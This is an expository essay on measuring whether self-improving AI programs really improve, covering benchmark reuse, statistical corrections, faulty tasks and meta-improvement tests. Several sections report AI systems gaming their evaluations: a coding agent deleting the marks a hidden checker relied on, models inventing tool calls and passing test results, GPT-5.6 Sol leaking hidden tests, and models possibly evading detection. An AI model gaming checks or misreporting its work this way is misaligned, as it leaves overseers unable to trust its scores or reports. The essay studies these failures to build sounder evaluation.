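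PowerPlay's strict rule can reject a version that solves more tasks overall. Suppose A solves 80 of 100 tasks from X and 20 of 100 from Y, while B solves 60 and 90. B solves 50 more tasks in total, but PowerPlay would reject it because it has lost at least 20 of the tasks that A could solve. Schmidhuber also describes a variant that lets the solver forget some things, provided that its average performance on earlier tasks doesn't fall. But an average requires choosing how to weight the tasks, which the strict rule avoided.

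The strict rule also works poorly for programs that act partly at random, as language models do. A program that solves each of 100 old tasks 99% of the time will solve all 100 in a single run only about 37% of the time, so an exact copy of it would usually fail the test of whether it can still solve every old task.

Checking for losses also takes time, and the list of tasks keeps growing. Schmidhuber proposes tracking which parts of the solver each task uses, so that a change to one part requires retesting only the tasks that depend on it. The system also chose the tasks itself, which is a harder problem for someone judging a claim of improvement. A solver with a thousand accepted tasks has certainly gained a thousand abilities, but they may be of little use. Schmidhuber hopes that such a solver will find outside tasks easier too, much as children later use skills they learned in play, but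 tests on outside tasks would be needed to show this.

### Accepting a rewrite for its score

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a benchmark in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They argue that nobody can prove in practice whether a change to an AI system will help, because the effect depends on details such as how the underlying language model learned to use its tools.

The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model that never changes and a small body of code around it. The agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system

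1. picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring high scores and agents with few offspring;
2. has the parent study the records of its own test runs and propose one new feature;
3. has the parent write that feature into a copy of its own code;
4. tests the new agent on coding tasks.

The new agent joins the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The score affects only how often an agent becomes a parent and which agent Zhang and colleagues report as the best.

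This leniency seems to have helped. In the run on SWE-bench, the new agents at rounds 4 and 56 scored below their parents, but their descendants later beat every earlier agent. A rule that kept only agents that outscored their parents would have discarded both. A system can therefore use a loose rule to decide which versions to keep working on and a strict one to decide whether the program has improved.

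Every agent first tried 10 tasks, and those that could still edit code tried 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent had to solve more than 40% of these 60 tasks and rank among the archive's top two to go on to 200. The rise on SWE-bench from 20.0% to 50.0% took 80 rounds and about two weeks. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the best score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search. The gain on the whole of Polyglot was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%, as one would expect when the search uses the same 50 tasks to choose the best agent and to measure it.

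Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements to later agents could not help with further changes. Scores rose early and then levelled off. In the other, the system had no archive and always modified its latest working version, so one bad change made later progress harder. The full system beat both. It matched the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench maintainers had checked, and it beat a popular human-designed agent on Polyglot, but it remained behind the best commercial systems of the time.

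They then tried the best agent under conditions that played no part in the search.

| Test | Original agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with the model o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, for the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, for the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

These are the most convincing results, because an agent that had only learned the quirks of its test would not have gained elsewhere. The last row is weaker evidence. If that test used 200 tasks, as the tests with other models did, a gain of 4.5 points is about the size of the error expected from chance.

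When the search used only the Python tasks in Polyglot, the resulting agent was slightly better at Python and worse at other languages than an agent from a search on all the tasks. Which agent is better overall depends on how much weight Python gets.

Some of the gain may come from more computation per task. The system's changes to itself included making several attempts at each problem and adding a second call to a language model to choose the best one. Each run had a time limit, but an agent can do more computation within the same limit. Comparing versions that use the same amount of computation would show how much of the gain remains.

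### A perfect score from a broken test

Zhang and colleagues also report a case in which the system gamed its score. When the record of its work became very long, the language model sometimes wrote a made-up tool call and its result, such as a set of passing tests, without running anything. They ran the system for 150 rounds to see if it could fix this problem in itself. The score ranged from 0 to 2 and depended on whether the records of three tasks contained made-up tool calls.

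The agent's code added special marks to the record whenever the agent used a tool, and a hidden checker looked for those marks in the model's own text to detect invented tool calls. One agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, one of which removed the marks despite instructions not to change them. The checker then found no marks in the model's text, but the model could still invent tool calls.

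The cheating agent had the highest score, so a rule that selected by score would have picked it over the honest one. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checker from the agents, and they found that agents gamed the score more often when the checker was visible. But the checker relied on marks produced by code that the agents could edit, so part of the test was inside the program being tested.

Later systems have changed what the search measures and what it may edit. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by "clade-level metaproductivity". A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, so the measure covers a family of agents rather than a single one. The survey describes it as an approximation to the Gödel machine, whose proofs also cover everything a rewrite leads to. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people fixed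 the method of keeping the archive and choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a successor called Hyperagents can edit its own self-modification procedure and has made gains in several domains. A higher score on coding tasks doesn't alone show that a program has become better at improving itself, though Zhang and colleagues assume that the two go together.

### Skill per unit of knowledge and experience

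All the rules so far credit a program for what it can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. François Chollet objected to this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). More built-in knowledge or practice can raise a program's skill at a task, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill.

His measure starts from a scope, a stated set of tasks. For each task it looks at the courses of practice that bring the system up to a required level of skill. It divides the difficulty of generalising from that practice to the task by the knowledge that the system started with plus the experience that it needed. Then it averages the results. In slightly simplified notation,

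$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{G_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right].$$

For each task T, $\omega_T$ is the weight people give it and $\theta_T$ is the required skill. C is a course of practice and $p_C$ is its probability. G is the difficulty of generalising, which is high when practice reveals little of the solution. P is the share of the solution that the system contained at the start, and E is the share it gained from experience.

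Three versions of a program all reach the required skill on a task with G = 0.6. The original starts with P = 0.1 and needs E = 0.5, so its fraction is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5), or 1. A rewrite that stores most of the solution in the code might have P = 0.5 and E = 0.1, which also gives 1. A rewrite that learns faster might have P = 0.1 and E = 0.2, which gives 2. An ordinary benchmark taken after practice would give all three the same score. One taken before practice would favour the version with the stored solution, much as a test with biased coins favoured the program that had hard-coded "guess two heads".

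Chollet defines G, P and E using the lengths of the shortest programs for the solution, with and without the practice data or the system's starting state. These lengths are Kolmogorov complexities, so nobody can compute them in general, and for short solutions the choice of reference machine can change the result. To use his measure, people must therefore choose a reference machine as well as the scope and the weights.

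ARC-AGI-3 puts part of this into practice and replaces the rest with careful design. Its scope is 135 games, 110 of them private. It measures experience as the number of actions a system takes before it first finishes a level. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the benchmark's release, expressed the hope that this count would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn.

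Nobody measures the knowledge that a player starts with. The designers try to make it equal by building the games from what they call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that things fall and that some things pursue goals. They leave out letters, numbers and cultural symbols. This works better for people than for a language model, which may have seen a vast number of similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle from the earlier, non-interactive ARC tests, used the tests' own numbering of the colours, which its prompt did not mention. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had trained on such puzzles. If so, in Chollet's terms, P was larger than it looked, and the score gave the model too much credit for learning.

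The benchmark also doesn't measure how hard it is to generalise, but one of its design rules comes close to Chollet's idea. To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If so, the games were probably too similar. The weights on later levels serve a similar purpose, since those levels combine everything the earlier ones taught.

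Within this scope, Astra learns more efficiently than people. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged about half as many per level. A successor that learned twice as fast could hardly score higher, because the total is capped at 100%. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. ARC Prize is now considering how its next benchmarks might evaluate recursive self-improvement.

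## Testing many versions on the same tasks

Good tasks take a long time to write and check, so a benchmark is usually small and a self-improving program is tested repeatedly on the same tasks. A version's score depends on both its true success rate over all tasks of that kind and its luck on these particular ones. A program that keeps the highest-scoring change therefore selects partly for luck, which doesn't carry over to other tasks. For instance, the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on Polyglot was smaller on the whole benchmark than on the 50 tasks that guided its search.

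### The best of 100 versions

Suppose a program writes 100 versions of itself and none of the rewrites helps. Every version has a true success rate of 50%, and the tester runs each on the same 200 tasks. Suppose also that the results of different versions are independent. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035.$$

The highest of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the best version will score about 59%. On 200 new tasks, it will score about 50%. The best of 10 versions would average 55%, and the best of 1,000 over 61%.

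The program may also test its versions one at a time and adopt each one that beats the best score so far. It would then record three or four improvements over the 100 versions, and the log would look like steady progress.

The inflation is largest when the versions' scores are independent. Small rewrites leave most results unchanged, so the scores are correlated, which is why common random numbers work. At a correlation of 0.9, the inflation falls from 9 points to about 3. But the real gains from small rewrites are also small.

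A program that learns from its scores can inflate them further. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on tests with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits random lists of answers, keeps the lists that score at least 50%, and takes their majority answer on each task. With 100 random lists and 200 tasks, the majority answers score about 65% on those tasks and 50%, no better than guessing, on any others.

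### Held-out tasks and corrections

The simplest remedy is to set aside tasks that play no part in the search and run only the final version on them, once. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on errors due to chance, gives the number of tasks this takes. If k versions each attempt n tasks, the probability that any score differs from the true success rate by more than ε is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^{2}n}.$$

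Testing one version on 738 tasks is enough to be 95% sure that its measured score is within 5 points of its true score. If the program sees the result and keeps changing itself, those tasks are no longer held out, and testing the next version takes another 738.

Real held-out sets are often far smaller. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems funded by OpenAI. OpenAI can see 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, and Epoch AI holds out the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the held-out ones. If OpenAI's access had helped the model, it would have scored higher on the problems OpenAI could see. But Epoch AI did not find even this 30-point gap statistically significant, so a held-out set of 20 problems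 would miss all but the largest effects.

The tester can also run all 100 versions on one set of tasks and correct for the number of versions. With k = 100, the same guarantee for every version takes 1,659 tasks, only 2.25 times as many as for one version. If the number of tasks is fixed, the correction instead raises the score each version needs. A single version needs about 56% on 200 tasks to show, with a 5% risk of error, that its true rate is above 50%. The Bonferroni correction divides that 5% by the number of versions, so each of 100 versions needs about 62%. The best of the 100 useless versions will usually score below that. Blum and Hardt applied this correction to the ten leading entries in a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Only the entries ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first.

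The tester must count every version the program tried, including those it threw away. The formula also assumes that nobody designed a version after seeing earlier scores on the same tasks, but a self-improving program uses those scores to design its next version. It would have written different versions if the scores had been different, so the correction has to cover every version it might have tested as well as the 100 it did test.

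### Telling the program less

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) extends the correction to a program that learns from its results. The method relies on the fact that limiting the answers a tester can give also limits how many versions the program might end up testing. Suppose the tester answers only "accepted" or "rejected" and stops after five acceptances. A hundred such answers can come in about 79 million different sequences. Because the number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions, about 5,300 tasks are enough to cover all of them.

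Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a method of this kind for competition leaderboards. The tester chooses a margin η and then, for each new version,

1. compares its score with the best score published so far;
2. publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of η, if it is higher by more than η;
3. otherwise repeats the old best score.

A program that learns only that it failed to beat the record gets no information it can use in the voting attack. In Blum and Hardt's simulation of the attack with 4,000 tasks, an ordinary leaderboard's error grew rapidly with the number of submissions, while the Ladder's error stayed small.

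The margin has to suit the number of tasks. Suppose the published score starts at 50% in the example of 100 useless versions. On 200 tasks, at least one version will almost certainly pass a 5-point margin by luck, while the chance with a 10-point margin is about one in six. Blum and Hardt also give a variant of the Ladder that sets its own margin, roughly one standard error of the difference in score between the two versions being compared.

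The Ladder's worst-case error shrinks with the cube root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes eight times as many tasks. A program that explores several branches, each with its own published record, needs even more tasks. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds, and each branch acts as a separate account.

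Dwork and colleagues' method, the reusable holdout, gives the program an open set of tasks to work with freely and keeps a second set hidden. The tester compares each version's scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the tester reports the open score, which reveals only that the hidden score is close to it. If they differ by more, the tester reports the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the tester stops reporting scores. The tester also adds random noise to the threshold so that the program can't work out its exact value.

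Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on data with 10,000 attributes and random labels, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. A classifier that used 500 attributes chosen by checking them against an ordinary holdout set appeared to be over 63% accurate on both the training and holdout data. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the truth. When the researchers made 20 attributes informative, the procedure still found a good classifier.

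Both sets held 10,000 examples. With 200 tasks in each set instead, the two scores of a version that had not memorised the open tasks would differ by more than 4 points about 42% of the time by chance, which would soon use up a small budget. A version that had memorised them would use up the budget too.

The table compares what each method needs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that its reported scores are within 5 points of the true scores. The methods in the last four rows allow the program to learn from its results.

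| Method | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Test the final version once on held-out tasks | 738 |
| Test 100 versions, all written in advance, on one set | 1,659 |
| Answer only yes or no, with at most five yeses in 100 | about 5,300 |
| Use fresh tasks for each of 100 versions | 165,900 |
| Ladder, 100 versions | about 280,000 |
| Reusable holdout, 100 versions and a budget of five | about 28 million |

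The last two figures come from worst-case theorems, and Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use. The Ladder's guarantee requires fewer tasks than fresh sets only in long searches. For 10,000 versions, it requires about 410,000 tasks, compared with about 26 million for fresh sets.

Reusing tasks often does less harm than it could in theory. Blum and Hardt found little inflation in the scores of the 1,785 entries to the photo contest. They suggest that people who check only whether a new entry clearly beats their old one are, in effect, already using the Ladder.

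### A budget for errors

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test and limit the probability of ever accepting a change that doesn't help. The tester sets a total risk δ, such as 5%, and the k-th test may use

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

The first test gets an allowance of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The allowances never add up to more than 5%, however many tests follow. The program can use any method to screen its ideas on development tasks. The tester then freezes one candidate, deducts the allowance for that test before seeing any result, and runs the old and new versions on newly drawn tasks. Rejected candidates use up their allowance too, and restarting the program must not reset the count of tests.

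The new tasks make it irrelevant how the program found its candidate, but they are expensive. Wu and colleagues show that a simple test will detect a true gain of μ with probability at least 1 − β if

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^{2}}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^{2}.$$

For an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain, this comes to about 8,100 tasks for the first test, 13,100 for the tenth and 18,200 for the hundredth. All 100 tests together would require about 1.6 million tasks, though more powerful tests can use fewer.

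Wu and colleagues ran a program 2,000 times, each time letting it adjust a numerical method over 40 rounds. When the program accepted any change that looked good on eight tasks, it made at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the runs. With the error budget it made none, and its final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. Using an ordinary test at the 5% level for each change also led to no errors, with fewer evaluations and a marginally higher final success rate. In a set of artificial simulations, the budget cut the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to 0.2% or less. Nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, and it also rejected more real improvements.

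In a small demonstration with an image classifier, the program trained three candidates in each of two rounds and picked the one with the best development score. The first winner beat its parent by 11.7 points on the development images and by 11.9 on 25,000 new draws, so the gate accepted it. The second led its parent by 0.43 points on the development images but trailed by 0.02 on the new draws, so the gate rejected it. A later audit on separate images put its lead at 0.04 points. A gain that disappears on new data is what one would expect from picking the luckiest of several nearly equal candidates.

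The shrinking allowance eventually slows the program's improvement. In the simulations, a test with at most 512 observations detected a gain of 0.10 about 29% of the time at a 5% risk, but under 5% of the time with the allowance for the tenth test. Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence any single test can give for a change has a fixed limit, the program will accept only finitely many changes. To keep improving under this rule, a program needs ever larger tests.

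### Faulty tasks and familiar ones

None of these remedies helps if the tasks are bad. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software-repair problems that human engineers had already checked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of them, which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those audited. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct repairs. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features not mentioned in the problem.

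The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4%, because OpenAI audited problems that a strong model found hard. But 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is 82, or about 16% of the benchmark. If no version could solve those fairly, none could fairly score above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

A faulty task that every version fails lowers all the scores equally and doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can become misleading when only some versions have seen the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, and each could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning drew on the software's release notes to guess a parameter that the hidden tests required. Suppose version A writes a correct repair with a sensible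 function name, but only version B passes because it remembers the name the tests require. A program that used this score to decide which changes to keep would be accumulating memorized answers, and it could do so by saving old solutions in its own notes.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. It later noted that pass rates on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and it has since audited that benchmark for faults too.

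### Tests with no room left

A sound test can stop being useful when the versions become too good for it. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports scores of about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the revised Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then claimed 98% for Astra. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), Astra solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

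The tier has only about forty problems, so a score of 98% leaves one unsolved. A successor could beat Astra by at most one problem, however much more capable it was.

A test can also be too hard to show differences between versions. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two (3%) and four other systems solved none. The test can't rank those four, and it could show that a rewrite had improved one of them only if the new version solved an open problem. Comparing a long series of versions requires tasks of many difficulties, so that there are always some the program solves only some of the time.

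### How to count cheating

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates (METR, 2026).

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
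| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post, but METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

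The rule for scoring cheating can change which version ranks higher. METR's usual rule puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. Counting cheating as success would put Sol far ahead of where the usual rule placed either model. Suppose that version A solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly and never cheats, while version B solves 45 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 35. B scores 45% if cheating counts as failure, 65% if it counts as success, and 56% (45 out of 80) if the tester discards the 20 tasks. A scores 50% under all three rules, so it ranks higher only when cheating counts as failure.

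Discarding cheating attempts can bias the result, because it removes the tasks on which a version cheated, and those may be the ones it could not otherwise solve. It also loses information. Sol's interval became very wide because METR had no data left for several of the longest tasks.

Counting cheats as failures is the safest of the three rules for a program that selects its own changes, but it works only for cheating that the tester detects. A version that cheats openly will lose to one that hides its cheating better. METR similarly worries that if future models misbehave much less in tests, it may be because they have learned to evade detection.

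### Changing the tasks midway

Worn-out, faulty or saturated tasks eventually have to be replaced, which makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. On the old Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of 48 problems (38%). In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) addressed errors in 42% of the whole benchmark's problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7. GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the revised set, so the gap between the two models' scores may partly reflect the revision.

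Part of the rise from 38% to 75% may come from the repairs. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.4 Pro would have failed all 19 of the problems that Epoch AI changed, then solved all 12 of the corrected ones. It would then score 30 out of 41 on the revised set, or 73%, without any change to the model. The true effect is surely smaller, but the two headline scores aren't enough to calculate how much smaller.

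Two different tests can be compared using the tasks they share. Suppose a new test keeps 50 of the old tasks and adds 50 harder ones. Version A scored 60% on the old test and also 60% on the tasks that were kept. Version B solves 70% of the shared tasks and 30% of the new ones, so it scores 50% on the new test. B did 10 points better than A on the shared tasks, even though its total score is 10 points lower.

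Later versions may solve nearly all the shared tasks, and then the new ones have to carry the scale. Designers of school examinations handle this with a formula known as the Rasch model, which gives each version an ability a and each task a difficulty d:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}.$$

If the shared tasks are equally hard and have d = 0, B's 70% gives it an ability of 0.85, and its 30% on the new tasks puts their difficulty at about 1.69. If a later version, C, solves 80% of the new tasks, its ability is about 3.08, which corresponds to 96% on the old ones, up from 60% and then 70% for the earlier versions. Under the model, a task that is harder for one version is harder for all of them, which may not hold if a rewrite gives the program a new skill.

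The link is reliable only if there are enough shared tasks. The revision left about thirty Tier 4 problems unchanged, and on thirty tasks even a 20-point difference could easily be chance. The program also must not have used the shared tasks to choose its versions. Suppose B is the best of the 100 useless versions, with a lucky 59% on the shared tasks and 50% on new ones that are no harder. The model would rate the new tasks as harder, which would inflate the scores of all later versions. A version that solved half of the new tasks would get 59% on the old scale.

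Keeping a working copy of each accepted version and running several of them on the new tasks gives a more reliable link. This is easier with programs than with people, who can't go back to what they knew ten years ago, but it fails if a version depends on a language model that its supplier has since withdrawn. Stored answers can partly substitute for a working copy when only the grading has changed. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that when Epoch AI found a fault in its grading of one Tier 4 problem in January 2026, it could regrade the models' old answers. Stored answers don't help with new tasks, because the old version never attempted them.

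## Testing whether the program has become better at improving itself

A program can get better at its tasks without getting better at rewriting itself. The tests described so far measure only performance on tasks, but Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that are better at designing machines. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, likewise says that recursive self-improvement requires a system that "gets better at getting better".

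Suppose version A solves 50 of 100 tasks. It makes twenty attempts at rewriting itself, and the best result, version B, solves 60. B then makes twenty attempts and produces version C, which solves 62. B solves more tasks than A, but it isn't yet clear that B is better at improving programs. C has the highest score partly because it started from B. B's attempts raised the score by only 2 tasks, while A's raised it by 10. B may be worse at rewriting programs, or a program that solves 60 tasks may be harder to improve than one that solves 50.

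A tester can find out whether A or B is better at improving programs by giving both the same program to improve, with the same number of attempts and the same amount of computing. Suppose this program, P, solves 40 tasks.

| | A | B, if it only performs better | B, if it also improves better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Score of its best rewrite of itself | 60 | 62 | 62 |
| Score of its best rewrite of P | 50 | 48 | 55 |

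The results in the middle column could arise if the step from A to B stored facts about the software in the test that help B solve the tasks but don't help it write better programs. In the last column, B is a better improver, but it gained little from improving itself because it had less left to improve. All these scores should come from held-out tasks.

### Steps to a target

In *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, Wang (2018) distinguishes how good a program is from how well it produces good programs. The model has a finite set of programs, each with a score and fixed probabilities of generating each of the others. At every step, the current program generates another, and the system switches to it if its score is better.

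A program's score is the expected number of steps the system needs to get from that program to a chosen target program, so a lower score is better. Because the scores and the switches between programs depend on each other, Wang avoids circularity by starting with the target, which scores 0, and adding the other programs one at a time, nearest first.

Wang's example has four programs, with program 1 as the target. Program 2 generates the target 75% of the time, so it needs 4/3 steps on average. Program 3 generates all four with equal probability and needs 8/3. Program 4 never generates the target, but it generates program 2 in 58% of its attempts, so it needs

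$$\frac{1}{0.58} + \frac{4}{3} \approx 3.06$$

steps. Program 4 has a 58% chance of improving on itself at the next step, against 50% for program 3, and yet it is further from the target. A tester who looked only one step ahead would pick the wrong one.

Wang also simulated random sets of up to about a million programs, starting from a program that picks uniformly at random. Guessing would take about a million tries to find the target in the largest set. When the search used the scores, the expected number of steps grew in proportion to the logarithm of the set's size, so each doubling added about the same number of steps. All 100 runs on one such set reached the target.

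However, calculating the scores takes longer than trying every program. Wang concedes this and suggests giving each program a design task that somebody can evaluate, then scoring the program on the result.

### Scoring an improver by the programs it improves

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, works this way. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, define an improver as a program that receives a scoring function u, a starting solution s and access to a language model L, and returns a solution that should score higher. They judge an improver I by its "meta-utility", its average result over a set D of tasks:

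$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big).$$

Every improver starts from the same solutions, so differences in starting quality cannot affect the comparison. STOP then runs the improver on its own code, using the meta-utility as the scoring function. The first improver prompts the model for several candidates and returns the best one.

Zelikman and colleagues ran STOP on a puzzle in which a program sees ten-bit strings labeled by a hidden rule, with some labels wrong, and must predict the labels of new strings. Over one to three rounds of self-improvement, the average score on fresh puzzles rose with GPT-4 as the language model but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. They then took one of the better improvers from a four-round run and tested it on five other tasks.

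| Task | Starting solution | First improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between strings on a grid | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network in two | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The bit puzzle without wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved improver did better on all five tasks, which is good evidence that it had learned something about improving programs in general. The average gain was about 21 points, but half of that came from the logic task, and the gain on the assignment task was 1.5 points. The measured improvement therefore depends heavily on which of these tasks a tester includes.

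Meta-utility still doesn't measure exactly how well a program makes better successors. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver can get better at the tasks in D without getting better at optimising itself, so scores within a run may not rise every round. They also don't claim full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

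*Darwin Gödel Machine* assumes that an agent that scores higher on coding tests is also better at rewriting itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that this assumption often fails. Agents with high benchmark scores did not reliably have the best descendants, a problem it calls the "Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch". The Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench had already produced two examples of this mismatch.

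*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a system that judges an agent by the benchmark scores of its descendants, or clade, and uses those scores to decide which agent to modify next. The system counts the tests that each clade's members have passed and failed to estimate a range of plausible success rates. It then draws one rate at random from each range and expands the clade with the highest draw, a method called Thompson sampling. The draw for a clade with 60 passes in 100 tests will usually fall between 0.5 and 0.7. The draw for a clade with 3 passes in 5 tests can fall almost anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, so it is the higher of the two nearly half the time, which gives the system more data on that clade.

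The resulting system outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot while using less processor time. The designers also prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the clade measure exactly would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. A real system can only estimate the measure from the descendants it has produced.

Clade scores are better suited to guiding a search than to showing that a program has become better at improving itself, because descendants inherit what their ancestor could already do. In the middle column of the table of A and B, B's rewrite of itself scores 62 and A's scores 60, although B is the worse improver. This doesn't matter in a search, where the goal is the best final agent, whether it came from a head start or from skill at improving. Clade scores also give A credit for C, although B wrote it.

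### The gain after a fixed number of steps

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, designed a test that isolates the part of a program that improves it. They doubted that getting better at tasks other than coding would also make an agent better at improving itself, since becoming a better poet would not make it better at editing its own code. Their "hyperagent" therefore combines two parts in one editable program. The task agent does the tasks, and the meta agent writes new versions of both parts, including itself.

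Their measure, improvement@k, works as follows:

1. Take a meta agent, and do not let it change during the test.
2. Give it a starting task agent, and let it write up to k new ones from that agent and its descendants.
3. Pick the new task agent with the best score on a validation set.
4. Report how far its score on separate test tasks exceeds the starting agent's.

The test used k = 50 and a task that had played no part in developing the agents, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The original meta agent had a median gain of 0.0, with an interval from 0 to 0.13. Meta agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to other tasks also had gains of about zero. Hyperagents that had developed on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots made large gains on the grading task. In a further comparison, nearly all of the benefit came from the transferred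 meta agent and hardly any from the task agent.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a program can become better at improving programs, and that the skill carries over to a new kind of task. However, the original task agent scored 0.0 because it didn't return its answers in the required format, so some of the gain comes from fixing the format. The baseline improver failed to fix this in fifty tries, which makes it easy to outperform.

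In the main experiments, which ran for 100 rounds, a control kept the original meta agent throughout while the task agents could change.

| Test score | Start | Original meta agent throughout | Hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing papers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.590 | 0.710 |
| Designing robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.213 | 0.348 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents beat the control significantly on both tasks. Their lead over the hand-adapted system was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that a program can revise its own improvement method better than a competent engineer can. Zhang and colleagues say the results do not show self-accelerating improvement.

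Each method was run only five times because the test takes so much computing. One run of improvement@50 may try 50 agents on up to 100 training tasks each, so measuring a single improver over five runs can take as many as 25,000 attempts, compared with 100 to score one agent on the same tasks. A program that ran this test after every rewrite would spend nearly all its computing on testing.

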